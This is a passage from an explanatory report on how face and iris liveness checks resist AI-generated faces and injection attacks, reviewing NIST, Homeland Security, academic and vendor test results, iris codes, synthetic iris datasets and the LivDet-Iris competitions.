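Comparing sessions may reveal a fake that looks perfect on its own. For example, forty people with forty different ID cards might all have used the same phone. NIST recommends identifying devices by their hardware and software characteristics, and watching for unusual locations or bursts of attempts. Microsoft lets a service label attempts from the same source, and blocks a label after too many suspicious attempts. Apple offers an approximate count of the App Attest keys a device has used over about 30 days, which can reveal a compromised phone that is supplying attestations for many others.

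Services can also compare faces to find one person enrolling under several names. NIST allows up to one search in 1,000 to return a false match. At that rate, a service could wrongly flag 100 of 100,000 honest applicants, so NIST requires a person to review a match before the service refuses anyone because of it.

Comparing devices and faces across identity checks gives good evidence of repeated abuse, but it does little against someone who attacks once or changes both each time. It also casts suspicion on families who share a phone and people who use a library computer. NIST requires services to assess the privacy risk and give applicants a way to contest the result.

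Privacy protections can also remove evidence of fraud. Lynch and Hanna explain that a Pixel phone signs every photo with a new key, so that nobody can link two pictures to the same owner. A service therefore could not use the signatures to discover that one phone had supplied forty faces. As a compromise, Apple lets a developer store two bits about each device, enough to record that it has been involved in fraud without identifying its owner.

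### A phone app or a web browser

An app can use more defenses than a browser page, such as attestation and protections against tampering while it runs. Microsoft offers its liveness check for both but recommends the app wherever possible, because the browser version lacks some of these protections and may be more vulnerable. Both versions meet the same standard for presentation attacks, so a certificate for that standard would not show this difference in protection. Entrust, another vendor, also advises customers to prefer capture in an app.

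Browsers have security features that let a page confirm it has loaded the genuine liveness software. These features protect an honest user from a page that somebody else has tampered with, but they are much less useful against a dishonest user, who controls the browser that enforces them. To reduce this weakness, Yoti's *Secure image capture* describes a browser component that protects each image as it is taken, so that the server can reject any image changed afterwards. Yoti (2026) says the technology detects both software and hardware injection and makes such attacks "considerably more difficult".

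A browser check reaches more people than an app because it needs no installation and works for those whose only device is a computer. Apple made App Attest available on macOS 27 in 2026, which narrows the gap between desktop and mobile apps but doesn't directly help web pages. A service that accepts both browsers and apps has to expect attackers to choose the easier route. It could ask browser users for more evidence or give them less access.

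### How much the error rates cover

The Verigram figures come from a vendor's test of its own system and cover only software cameras in browsers. AWS publishes laboratory results for presentation attacks but none for injection, and Google's percentages measure how many devices qualify, not how many attacks succeed. Most figures on the growth of the threat also come from people who sell or promote the defences. Carta cites a 783% rise in injection attacks in 2024, from the vendor iProov. Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence's *2026 Injection Attack Detection Market Report & Buyer's Guide* (2026) forecasts 122 million attempts in 2026 and more than 301 million in 2028. Neither number measures how many attempts succeed.

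Vendors mostly sell injection detection as part of a larger product and use different terms for it, which makes their products hard to compare. Cryptographic defences also don't have an error rate the way a detector does. Forging a signature without the key is practically impossible, but a flaw like Nikon's can let anyone who knows about it succeed every time until the manufacturer fixes it.

Better figures may exist but be unpublished. NIST requires identity-check providers to test their forgery-detection software and document how many fakes it misses, but providers only have to share the results with client organisations that ask.

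## How face checks have fared against AI-made faces

Researchers, government laboratories and vendors have published tests of how well face checks resist attack, but few of these tests used synthetic faces. The large government tests used physical objects such as prints, screens and masks. Most figures on synthetic faces come from small or old studies, or from companies that sell the defences.

### Commercial services in 2022

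*Seeing is Living?* (2022) is one of the oldest and most direct tests of commercial services. Li, Wang and colleagues built a testing framework, LiveBugger, and tried it on the liveness services of six unnamed vendors, chosen largely for their share of the Chinese market. They assumed that the attacker had a single photograph of the victim and used six generation methods to make fakes from it. A fake counted as a success only if it passed liveness detection, the face match and, where the vendor had one, a separate deepfake detector.

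The vendors offered up to four kinds of check. The last column shows how the most successful generation method did.

| Check | What the user supplies | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Single picture | A selfie | Over 95% at two of five vendors |
| Silent video | A short video without instructions | At least 40% at all five vendors, over 90% at one |
| Spoken digits | A video of the user reading out random digits | Over 60% at one of four vendors |
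| Prompted actions | A video of the user blinking, turning their head and so on | Up to 80% at one of two vendors |

Li and colleagues found that random prompts made the checks only slightly harder to pass. Most services that asked for spoken digits did not check that the lips matched the sound. One vendor claimed to check this, but its service accepted a video in which the lips did not move. Services that asked for actions confirmed that the movement took place, but a synthetic face can also move.

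Only two of the six vendors ran a deepfake detector. One vendor's detector accepted 37% of genuine videos and about 60% of the fakes from one generation method, so it did worse than random guessing against that method.

The services also rejected many genuine samples. Across five vendors, the share of genuine pictures accepted ranged from 42% to 99%, and the share of genuine videos from 25% to 97%. Two vendors accepted fake pictures more often than genuine ones (78% against 68%, and 56% against 42%). This comparison is a bit unfair to the vendors because the researchers selected the two sets of pictures differently, and the genuine ones came from social media and weren't taken for identity checks. Services that rejected more genuine pictures tended to be harder to fool, as one would expect from the threshold trade-off.

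The researchers sent most of their fakes straight to the vendors' servers, bypassing any defence an app might have had against injection. They also tested several finished apps that relied on these services, and most were vulnerable. The vendors acknowledged the findings, and one announced that it was working on deepfake detection. The services and the generators have had more than four years to change since then, so none of these percentages is a reliable estimate for a product on sale today.

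### Prints, screens and masks

In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a much larger test with very different attacks, all of them physical. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE)* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) compared 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 21,000 genuine pictures and 20,000 pictures of attacks. NIST kept the pictures secret and named a type of attack only if several developers could detect it well.

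The table covers attacks meant to impersonate somebody else. For each type, it shows the result of the algorithm that did best, with the threshold set to reject 1% of genuine pictures.

| Attack | Pictures | Attacks accepted by the best algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Print or screen, with its edges in view | 1,417 | 0% |
| Print or screen, with its edges out of view | 1,417 | 0.5% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% |
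| Undisclosed (type 7) | 4,573 | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed (type 1) | 1,119 | 7% |
| Undisclosed (type 4) | 619 | 13% |

These figures overstate how well any one product performed. Different algorithms had the best results in different rows, so no single product matched every figure in the column, and the best of 82 results is likely to include some luck. Type 4 attacks were hard for all the algorithms. An operator who wanted to accept no more than 1% of them would have had to reject 20% of genuine pictures, even with the algorithm that did best on that measure.

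Errors rose for every algorithm when the edges of the print or screen were out of view, in some cases by a lot. Presumably some algorithms relied more on the edge of a tablet, or the hands holding it, than on the face. Ngan and colleagues also found that adding together the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack.

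NIST's test left out injection attacks, checks that prompt the user, and depth or infrared sensors. That explains how it found some near-perfect detectors a year after Li and colleagues had easily fooled commercial services.

### Homeland Security's tests of products

The US Department of Homeland Security has since tested commercial products in rounds. Its tests separate "active" systems, which ask the user to do something, from "passive" ones, which only analyse the images. In the 2024 round, 661 volunteers took selfies on phones the vendors had chosen, and the department asked vendors to aim for a 1% rate of rejecting genuine users, according to Biometric Update. The department tested active systems on people in real time and passive systems on pictures taken earlier, so their results are not directly comparable. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS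 evaluation* reports that a passive system from the vendor ID R&D caught every attack.

The 2025 round, which Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase* describes as focused on presentation attacks, included 6 active and 12 passive systems. These are the figures that Biometric Update gives for the three best known:

| Vendor | Type | Attacks accepted | Genuine samples rejected |
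|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | About 6% |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |

Only one of the 12 passive systems, Paravision's, stayed within the department's limit for accepted attacks, compared with three of the six active systems. Only two other passive systems came close. A Paravision executive said the results disproved the idea that passive liveness is the weaker option. The results show that one passive system can match good active ones, but they are poor evidence that passive systems generally do.

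Eight of the 12 passive systems met the department's limit for rejecting genuine samples, so the typical passive product rejected acceptably few honest users but let through too many attacks. Some vendors may have set a lenient threshold. A stricter one might have brought a few of their products within the limit for attacks while rejecting more genuine users, but we can't tell from a single pair of error rates per product.

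Speed is hard to compare too, because Paravision's 2.3 seconds is the time its software needed to run, while Idemia's 23 seconds covers the user's whole transaction.

The department publishes results under code names, and vendors decide whether to identify themselves. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* links Identy.io to the system that accepted no attacks. Facephi, another vendor, called its score in the 2024 round "outstanding". Vendors with poor scores have little reason to come forward, so a buyer who relies on press releases will mostly hear about good results, even though the full tables contain many bad ones.

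These rounds were not designed to measure defences against AI-made faces. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the department decided in September 2026 to start testing this. Until those results arrive, the 2025 figures give a rough idea of how well systems detect synthetic faces shown on a screen, but no indication of how well they detect injected ones.

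### Honest users in bad light

Researchers from the department and its contractor SAIC also measured how worse conditions affect genuine users. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive systems with 634 paid volunteers and three phone models. Some pictures came from a well-lit booth where staff guided the volunteer. Others came from the same booth in near darkness, or from an app that took the selfie automatically in good light, as most real services do. Each vendor had set its system to reject about 1% of genuine samples.

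In good light with staff help, seven of the nine systems rejected at most 3% of genuine samples on every phone. Four systems met that limit with the automatic app, and only one did in low light. One system rejected nobody in good light, but in low light it rejected 66% of volunteers on one phone and 4% on another.

Howard and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of the conditions from differences between systems and phones. For a typical system, the model predicts these rates, which the last column applies to an invented 100,000 honest users:

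| Conditions | Genuine samples rejected | Of 100,000 honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Good light, staff help | 1.4% | 1,400 |
| Good light, automatic app | 2.8% | 2,800 |
| Low light, staff help | 5.4% | 5,400 |

The study included no attacks, so the system that did best in all three conditions may be excellent or may accept almost anything. A check that never rejects anyone would also get a perfect score here. The results do show that a rejection rate for genuine users measured in a well-lit laboratory is too optimistic for selfies that people take at home.

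### Live face swaps

The best recent academic evidence on injected synthetic video comes from *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brno University of Technology. The researchers built a prototype that looks for traces of AI generation while the user follows random prompts. Six volunteers each completed 6 genuine sessions and 12 in which software replaced their face with someone else's in real time. The researchers used two face-swapping tools to impersonate 24 people and injected the fake video in place of the camera's output.

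The prototype accepted 2 of 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few sessions, both rates are very uncertain. Even if the sessions had been independent, the data would fit an attack acceptance rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 10%. The same six people appear throughout, so the sessions were not independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

The researchers also excluded sessions in which the user ran out of time, and did not record how many there were. A real service would treat those sessions as failures. Counting them that way could lower the 2.8% acceptance rate for attackers and raise the 11.1% rejection rate for honest users.

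Services in the LiveBugger study mostly just checked that the requested movement had happened. The Brno prototype also uses the movement to expose flaws in fakes, because generators have more trouble with unusual poses and with objects in front of the face. One of its detectors, which had not been trained on fakes from either tool, had an area under the curve of 87.8% while the user held still and an average of 98.8% across the prompted actions. Guessing would give 50%.

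Asking users to turn their head seemed to be the most effective prompt, though with six people the advantage could be chance. Asking them to change expression made no clear difference. Asking them to cover part of their face, which earlier research had recommended, lowered the detector's score against one of the two tools from 91.0% to 84.0%. Firc and colleagues conclude that services should keep retesting their prompts as the tools change, which seems right, although the finding rests on one tool and a small sample.

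Attacks were also slower. The typical genuine user took 3.1 seconds to complete an action, compared with 3.6 and 4.0 seconds for the two face-swapping tools. This delay would be a weak test on its own, with an area under the curve of 73.2%, and it depends on the attacker's hardware.

*Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* tests a different signal, the movement of the phone during the selfie. It introduces 375 sensor recordings from 30 people who used a commercial selfie check. The comparison cases were stand-ins for attacks, such as recordings from a stationary phone, and the researchers caution that these do not fully evaluate injection attacks.

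Vendors have also begun to commission laboratory tests of injection attacks. Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reports that Idemia's injection defence stopped every attack the laboratory BixeLab tried. A perfect score is stronger evidence when the test includes more attempts. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, because at that rate a run with no successes would happen about 5% of the time. The limit is 3% for 100 attempts and 0.3% for 1,000. The same rule applies to Identy.io's 0%. It also assumes that future attacks resemble those in the test, which is a bold assumption when new generators appear every few months.

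### What the attack tools were shown to do

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) covers 17 face-swapping tools and 8 camera-injection tools, which its researchers collected between July 2024 and April 2025. The report doesn't support the claim that attackers can fool certified liveness systems, though vendors have cited it as proof.

The researchers assessed the 17 face-swapping tools only from the tools' own documentation and websites, without testing them. According to those sources, five could swap faces in real time, and three of those five could also feed the result into a live check. Six reportedly reproduced subtle expressions well, and two had special handling for lighting. Developers may exaggerate, and some of the tools have probably improved or disappeared since.

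The assessment of the injection tools went further, but the researchers describe it as high-level, did not validate the tools against every commercial product, and gave no acceptance rates. They judged that most of the tools had trouble responding to prompts in time. The tools generally failed against apps with integrity checks, in the researchers' judgment, although some could get past checks in a browser. This agrees with Microsoft's and Entrust's advice to prefer apps.

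The World Economic Forum report concludes that a moderately good face swap, combined with injection, can deceive "certain biometric systems" under specific conditions. It doesn't identify the systems or the conditions, and it gives no result for any certified product. Elsewhere the report describes the tools as having "limited ability to bypass advanced KYC systems", but warns that this may soon change. Certified systems may well be vulnerable to injection, particularly if their certificates cover only presentation attacks, but the report doesn't show this.

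### Attempts in the field

Unlike laboratories, which count how many of their own attacks succeed, companies that protect banks usually count how many attacks they notice. Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* reports that Group-IB, a cybersecurity firm, recorded 8,065 attempts to get past one financial institution's liveness checks between January and August 2025. The attackers injected AI-generated images while applying for loans. That is about 33 attempts a day, so this kind of attack is routine. The number doesn't show how many attempts succeeded or how many people were behind them, and one persistent group could account for thousands.

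Nobody can work out the success rate from such a count either. The count may include only the attempts that the institution caught. In that case, 8,065 caught attempts imply about 250 undetected successes if the check accepts 3% of attacks, and about 3,460 if it accepts 30%. A worse check also produces a lower count for the same number of attacks, because it catches fewer.

Other field figures have the same problem. Lim (2025) reports in *Finance companies fight back against AI deepfakes* that over 70% of new enrolment attempts at some firms were fake. A few automated operations can raise that share quickly, because attackers can try repeatedly while honest customers enrol once. Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) links deepfakes to one in five biometric fraud attempts.

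Estimates of the growth in injection attacks vary widely. Entrust puts the yearly rise at 40%, while the World Economic Forum cites an 88% rise in 2025 reported by another vendor, Jumio. Both are far below iProov's figure for 2024. Each company sees only attacks on its own customers, and a company that improves its detector will record more attacks even if the real number stays the same. The figures are therefore evidence that injection attacks are growing, but of little more.

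### Human reviewers

When software is unsure, a service can pass the case to a person. The World Economic Forum recommends this for risky cases. It also recommends that vendors give a short reason for each alert, such as a suspected software camera, so that reviewers decide consistently. None of the tests above measured how accurate trained reviewers are on real identity checks.

The closest evidence comes from ordinary people, whose accuracy ranged from near chance to 85% among Kim and Kim's participants. Even 85% would be a weak final safeguard. Suppose a service sends reviewers 1,000 doubtful cases, 100 of which are attacks, and they judge both attacks and honest users correctly 85% of the time. They would stop 85 attacks and miss 15. They would also reject 135 of the 900 honest users, so most of the people they rejected would be genuine.

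Trained reviewers might do better, especially with time to replay a video and check data about the device. They would probably have helped a lot in 2022. Li and colleagues noticed that some synthetic videos of people performing actions looked unreal to humans but still passed the deepfake detector. Obvious fakes have become rarer as generators have improved, so a reviewer today probably helps more by spotting an inconsistent address or forty applications from one phone than by studying the face.

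### Which results are comparable

| Source | Systems | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Services of six vendors, 2022 | Synthetic pictures and videos, mostly sent straight to the server | Over 90% accepted at the weakest vendors |
| Ngan and colleagues | 82 passive algorithms, 2023 | Physical only | Best algorithm accepted 0% to 13%, depending on the attack |
| Biometric Update | 18 products, 2025 round | Presentation attacks | Four systems within the limit for accepted attacks |
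| Howard and colleagues | Nine passive products | None | Genuine rejections about two to four times higher in harder conditions |
| Firc and colleagues | One research prototype, 2026 | Injected live face swaps | 2 of 72 accepted, 4 of 36 genuine sessions rejected |
| Burt | One product, 2026 | Injection | None accepted |
| World Economic Forum | 25 attack tools | No measured attacks on a named product | No acceptance rate |
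| Biometric Update | One financial institution, 2025 | Injected AI-generated images | 8,065 attempts, successes unknown |

Comparisons are safest between products in the same test. NIST tested all the algorithms on the same pictures and set their thresholds by the same rule, so an algorithm with a lower error rate on a given attack really did better on it. Within one Homeland Security round, readers can compare systems of the same type, active or passive, as long as they consider both error rates together.

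Comparisons between tests are much weaker than comparisons within one. Paravision faced presentation attacks and the Brno prototype faced injected face swaps, so their rates of 1.7% and 2.8% don't show that the two are about equally secure. NIST's 1.2% for one undisclosed attack isn't comparable with either, because NIST set the threshold after seeing the scores, which no operator can do.

The LiveBugger and Brno tests used the most similar attacks, but the drop in success rates from over 90% to 2.8% is not a reliable measure of progress. The first figure describes the weakest commercial services of 2022, and the second describes a prototype tested with six people in good daylight. LiveBugger also required a fake to pass the face match, which makes its high success rates more striking. The Brno result is evidence that prompts and a good detector can together catch current face swaps. The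 Idemia test shows whether one product on sale today can do so, but the question remains open for the others.

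## Iris and retina scans

Some identity systems examine the eyes instead of the whole face. Most of them scan the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, and identify a person by its texture. News reports often call this a "retina scan", but retinal recognition uses the pattern of blood vessels in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye.

Iris and retina scans need different equipment. An iris scanner photographs the front of the eye, usually from no more than arm's length, using near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red that people can see. This light reduces reflections and brings out more texture, according to Zhang, Hart and colleagues (2025), in *Generating a Biometrically Unique and Realistic Iris Database*. It helps most with brown eyes, whose pigment hides much of the pattern in ordinary light. A retinal scanner has to send light through the pupil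 and focus the reflected light, so the user puts one eye close to a lens, looks at a fixed point and keeps still.

Ordinary phone and laptop cameras don't scan irises or retinas well. A service can ask almost anyone for a selfie, but for a reliable eye scan it would usually have to send the user to special equipment.

### From an eye to a code

Most iris systems still follow a method that the computer scientist John Daugman published in 1993. In outline:

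1. Software finds the inner edge of the iris, at the pupil, and the outer edge, at the white of the eye.
2. It unrolls the ring into a rectangle of fixed size, so that a close picture and a distant one line up.
3. It runs filters over the rectangle. Each filter is a small ripple, and its response depends on where the light and dark bands in the texture fall.
4. It turns each response into bits by recording the rough position of the bands and ignoring how strong they are.

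The result is an iris code, which has 2,048 bits in Daugman's design. Modern systems also make a mask that marks the bits spoiled by eyelids, eyelashes or reflections, and leave those bits out of the comparison. The software compares two codes by the share of bits that differ, called the Hamming distance:

distance = usable bits that differ ÷ all usable bits

Here is a toy version with 12 bits, in which an eyelash covers the last two:

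| Code | First ten bits | Bits that differ from the enrolled code | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled eye | 1011001011 | | |
| Same eye, new picture | 1001001010 | 2 of 10 | 0.2 |
| Stranger's eye | 0010011110 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 |

A low distance means a match, the reverse of the similarity score for faces. With a threshold of 0.317, the new picture passes and the stranger fails. Zhang, Hart and colleagues cite that threshold from Daugman's work, where it gave a false match rate of one in a million across more than 200 billion comparisons.

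Two full codes can differ in 649 of their 2,048 bits, a share of just under 0.317, and still match. The bits of two unrelated irises agree only by chance, about half the time, like coin tosses. If a code had only ten independent bits, two unrelated irises would differ in three or fewer about one time in six. Neighbouring bits in a real code are correlated, so its 2,048 bits are equivalent to only a few hundred independent tosses, but that is enough to make a share as low as 0.317 very rare.

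As with faces, these figures describe strangers who aren't trying to imitate anyone. A good copy of Ruta's iris would produce nearly the same code as her real one. The code is also sensitive. *Synthetic Iris Image Databases and Identity Leakage* (Sawilska and Trokielewicz, 2025), a review of methods for making artificial iris pictures, includes two older methods that start from a person's iris code and construct a picture that yields a similar one. Somebody who steals a database of codes may therefore be able to recover usable pictures, and the owners can't change their irises as they would a password.

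### Synthetic irises and the people in them

Researchers started making synthetic iris images mainly because real ones are hard to get. European law treats biometric data as sensitive, and Zhang, Hart and colleagues cite a survey in which only 81 of 158 supposedly public iris databases were available. Early methods painted textures or stitched them together. Most recent methods use a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One generates images and the other classifies them as real or synthetic, and training continues until the second often mistakes generated images for real ones.

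Zhang, Hart and colleagues instead used a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing random noise step by step. They began with 6,989 colour photographs taken with a good ordinary camera, kept 1,757 of the best, and rotated each in 12 ways to get 21,084 training pictures. The model generated blue, green or brown irises on request. To check whether these were new, the researchers compared every generated iris with every training iris. The average distance was 0.46, close to the 0.5 expected for unrelated eyes, and Sawilska and Trokielewicz report that none matched.

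Other generators have not done as well. Sawilska and Trokielewicz describe an experiment with StyleGAN3, a widely used GAN, in which some of the generated irises matched people in the training data almost perfectly. The copying increased the longer the model trained, which is a problem because longer training also makes the images more realistic. A dataset shared freely because its makers consider it synthetic could therefore contain the biometric data of real people who never agreed to its use.

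Developers have two main ways to keep generated irises from coming too close to real ones. They can penalise the generator during training whenever its output comes too close, as in iWarpGAN, or they can filter the output afterwards. One team that generated infant irises from 1,920 pictures of 17 babies discarded every generated iris whose distance from a real one was below 0.5. The final set contained 1,000 of the 5,000 generated pictures.

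The evidence on StyleGAN3 is mixed. In a later study, researchers used it with no special safeguard and saw no significant leakage, and Sawilska and Trokielewicz suggest that its design may reduce leakage. Their suggestion seems too hopeful, since the worrying experiment also used StyleGAN3. The amount of training and the size of the data set probably matter more than the choice of model, so anyone who publishes synthetic irises should run the comparison each time.

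### What iris liveness detection looks for

An iris scanner faces some of the same attacks as a selfie camera, such as prints and screens, and some of its own. People have tested scanners with glass and plastic eyes, dead people's eyes, and textured contact lenses, which have a pattern printed on them. The eye behind a contact lens is alive, so detecting a pulse or a blink would not show whether the texture belongs to the eye. The software has to determine that separately.

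Fake irises differ from real ones in small ways. Paper has a grain, a printed contact lens has a regular pattern over the iris, and an artificial eye has the wrong surface. Early detectors measured such textures with fixed formulas. Newer ones are neural networks trained on labelled examples, much like the face detectors described earlier.

In *Diff-IrisPAD*, Sharma, Yadav and colleagues (2026) tried to detect attacks without needing examples of them. They blurred genuine iris pictures and added noise, then trained a diffusion model to restore them. Because the model has only learned to restore real irises, it should restore a fake badly, so a large difference between the original and restored pictures is a sign of an attack. They set the threshold to reject about 10% of genuine irises and never used an attack to tune it.

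The detector wrongly accepted 1% of one group of artificial objects and 4% of the eyes of dead people, but 47% of prints, 82% of contact lenses and 83% of generated irises. It also rejected 11% of genuine irises. Random guessing with the same rejection rate would accept 89% of the fakes, so the detector was barely better than guessing against generated irises. This makes sense, because a good generator produces the kind of texture that the model has learned to restore.

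Synthetic pictures can also help train detectors. In *A Multi-domain Image Translative Diffusion StyleGAN for Iris Presentation Attack Detection*, Yadav and Ross (2025) built a generator that turns a picture of an eye into one of a similar eye, shown as a print or with a cosmetic lens. They added 7,780 generated pictures of each category to a real training set and tested five detectors on two other collections, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine eyes.

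On the harder collection, from the 2020 round of the LivDet-Iris competition, the average share of attacks caught rose from 68.4% to 72.2%. All five detectors improved, by between 1 and 7 percentage points. In the summary of their paper, Yadav and Ross report a bigger gain on that collection, from 93.41% to 98.72%, but their detailed results show that gain on an older and easier collection. The benefit is modest, and more than a quarter of the attacks still got through.

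Detectors can also be trained on synthetic pictures alone. Sawilska and Trokielewicz describe contact lens detectors trained on 8,334 generated pictures to avoid using pictures of real people's eyes. These reached an area under the curve of 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.97 for detectors trained on the same number of real pictures.

### The 2023 competition

LivDet-Iris is a series of public competitions in iris liveness detection that began in 2013. *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (Tinsley, Purnapatra and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2023 edition, the first to include irises made by GANs.

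The test set had 6,500 genuine irises and 6,832 fakes, of which 6,000 were generated. The organisers trained two GANs on 407,425 genuine scans and saved each one at three stages of training. The earliest versions produced visible bubbles in the texture, but the organisers found the later images virtually indistinguishable from real scans. Some scanners shift the image to centre the pupil and fill the gap with a grey bar. The GANs imitated these bars imperfectly, so the organisers pasted in clean ones to remove the giveaway.

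Three teams entered eight algorithms, and ran them on their own computers without knowing which pictures were fake. The organisers also tested their own networks, and 300 people recruited online, who judged 50 pictures each. The table shows each team's best algorithm, with the rate for generated irises averaged over the three stages:

| Judge | Prints accepted | Artificial eyes and decorated prints accepted | Generated irises accepted | Genuine irises rejected |
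|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer IGD, Germany | 0.6% | 0% | 45% | 35% |
| Beijing University of Civil Engineering and Architecture | 23% | 1.5% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Hochschule Darmstadt and IDVisionCenter, Germany | 1.5% | 1.1% | 67% | 42% |
| Organisers' network, not trained on these GANs | 0% | 0% | 94% | 0.3% |
| Same network, trained on these GANs | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 300 people | 30% | 7% | 45% | 38% |

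None of the three teams' algorithms could reliably detect the generated irises. Random guessing gives an acceptance rate for fakes and a rejection rate for genuine samples that add up to 100%, whatever the odds used. The Fraunhofer algorithm's rates add up to 80%, the Beijing one's to 95% and the Darmstadt one's to 109%. A different threshold would not have made them reliable, since their areas under the curve on the most realistic irises were 0.59, 0.50 and 0.45, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

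All three teams had trained on synthetic irises, but from other generators. After the organisers trained their network on images from the two GANs used in the test, its acceptance rate for generated irises fell from 94% to 0.3%, with hardly any more genuine irises rejected. The GANs left detectable traces, but only software that had already seen their output could find them. Tinsley and colleagues call that setting "less-than-realistic", and a defender is unlikely to have training images from an attacker's generator in advance.

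The organisers also tried using each GAN's discriminator, the half that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones, as a detector. Five of the six versions labelled every picture an attack, including all 6,500 genuine irises, so their attack acceptance rate was 0%.

The competition had two winners because the result depended on how the errors were averaged. If every picture counts equally, generated irises dominate the average and the Fraunhofer algorithm wins with an error of 37.31%. If every type of attack counts equally, the Beijing algorithm wins with 22.15%, but this method gives four pictures of contact lenses as much weight as 2,000 generated irises.

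The people did about as well as the best algorithm, and neither was far from guessing. They spotted two-thirds of the early generated irises, which had bubbles, misshapen pupils or smudged eyelashes, but only about half of the later ones. They also mistook 38% of genuine scans for fakes, which suggests that most had little idea what a near-infrared picture of an eye should look like. Trained examiners might do better, but the 2023 test included none.

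### Results since 2023

Detectors still struggle with generated irises they have not been trained on. Sharma and colleagues trained five networks on every type of attack except generated irises. In testing, the networks accepted 46% to 60% of the generated irises and rejected 1% to 4% of genuine ones. The 2023 entrants did worse, but the images in this test came from other collections, some of them old, so the difference may not reflect progress.

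Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models for Open Set Iris*, tested whether large general-purpose image models would perform better. They collected 81,024 near-infrared pictures, including 14,167 synthetic irises, and left out one type of attack at a time. They measured the equal error rate, the level at which the two kinds of error are equally common. Guessing gives 50%. On synthetic irises, the models DINOv3 and CLIP had equal error rates of 34.8% and 44.6%.

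They then retrained a small part of each model on the known attacks, and the rates rose to 49.7% and 50.0%. For faces, partial retraining had reduced errors on unfamiliar collections, and Anand and colleagues found the same for irises when the new collection contained familiar kinds of attack. With retraining, one model's equal error rate on one such collection was only 1.8%. Retraining therefore helped with images from a new camera but made the models worse at detecting new kinds of fake, presumably because they came to rely on traces of the attacks they were trained on. Anand and colleagues suggest that the results were poor because general image models learn to ignore small differences in texture, which helps them recognise a dog in any light but makes it harder to detect a printed contact lens.

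In the same study, models trained on near-infrared scans mostly failed on colour photographs of eyes, the kind an ordinary phone takes. The best had an equal error rate of 18%, but to accept no more than 5% of attacks it would have had to reject nearly all genuine users. The study also counted eyes with cataracts, glaucoma or other damage as something a detector should flag, so by its rules a detector would be right to reject a living, honest user with an eye disease.

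In the sixth LivDet-Iris competition, held in 2025, the German company Dermalog had the best results in all four evaluations, according to Biometric Update's *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition* (2025). Most of the other entries, about half a dozen, came from universities. One task used attacks that the payments company PayEye had seen or expected, such as prints, e-book readers and doll eyes. Another used irises morphed with deep-learning models, and a third used modern textured contact lenses. The last evaluation tested a complete system with physical fakes, and Dermalog was the only entrant.

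Dermalog's software caught 99.99% of the lenses, whereas the five networks of Sharma and colleagues accepted between 96% and 99% of lenses when trained without them. The two results are compatible because a company can collect many kinds of lens before a competition, while Sharma and colleagues deliberately withheld all lenses from training. The organisers considered the payment conditions and the morphs still difficult, though Biometric Update gives no error rates for either. The University of Notre Dame (2025) now distributes the morphed irises to researchers, so other teams can run the same test.

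### The difference between a picture and an eye

The organisers gave the generated irises of 2023 directly to the software as files, without using a scanner. Tinsley and colleagues note that such images are more likely to be used in an injection attack than in a presentation attack. An acceptance rate of 95% is therefore the rate once capture integrity has failed, not the chance that somebody could pass by presenting a generated iris to a scanner.

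To fool a working scanner, an attacker would need a physical object that looks right in near-infrared light, at the right size and distance, and the object itself leaves traces that a detector can find. Iris detectors did far better against physical fakes. The organisers' network that accepted 94% of the generated files accepted none of the 832 physical fakes, while rejecting 0.3% of genuine irises. This result somewhat overstates how well the network would do on unfamiliar fakes, since it had trained on many similar objects, including some from both of the universities that supplied the test pictures. Nobody in the competition tested printed versions of the generated irises. A detector that looks for paper should catch them as easily as prints of real irises, but that still needs testing.

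The 2023 competition also invited companies to submit whole scanners, but none did, and there was only one entrant in 2025. Public evidence on complete iris systems is therefore thin, even though they are the most relevant to a real attack.

Injection is also harder against a dedicated scanner, such as one at a border or in a shop, than against a selfie check, because the operator owns the device and can seal it, watch it and give it a key for signing its pictures. An attacker would have to tamper with the device or its connection to the server. A service that accepted iris pictures from users' own devices would face all the problems with software cameras and altered phones described earlier, and would have weaker detectors. Zhang, Hart and colleagues warn that realistic generated irises could help attackers, but the ones they generated are colour pictures of the iris alone, without eyelids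 or lashes, and are quite different from what a near-infrared scanner records.

### Retinal scans

Carleton Simon and Isadore Goldstein proposed identifying people by their retinal blood vessels in 1935, and in the 1980s the company EyeDentify sold scanners for secure buildings. The method never became common, largely because users dislike putting an eye to a lens and because a small movement spoils the scan.

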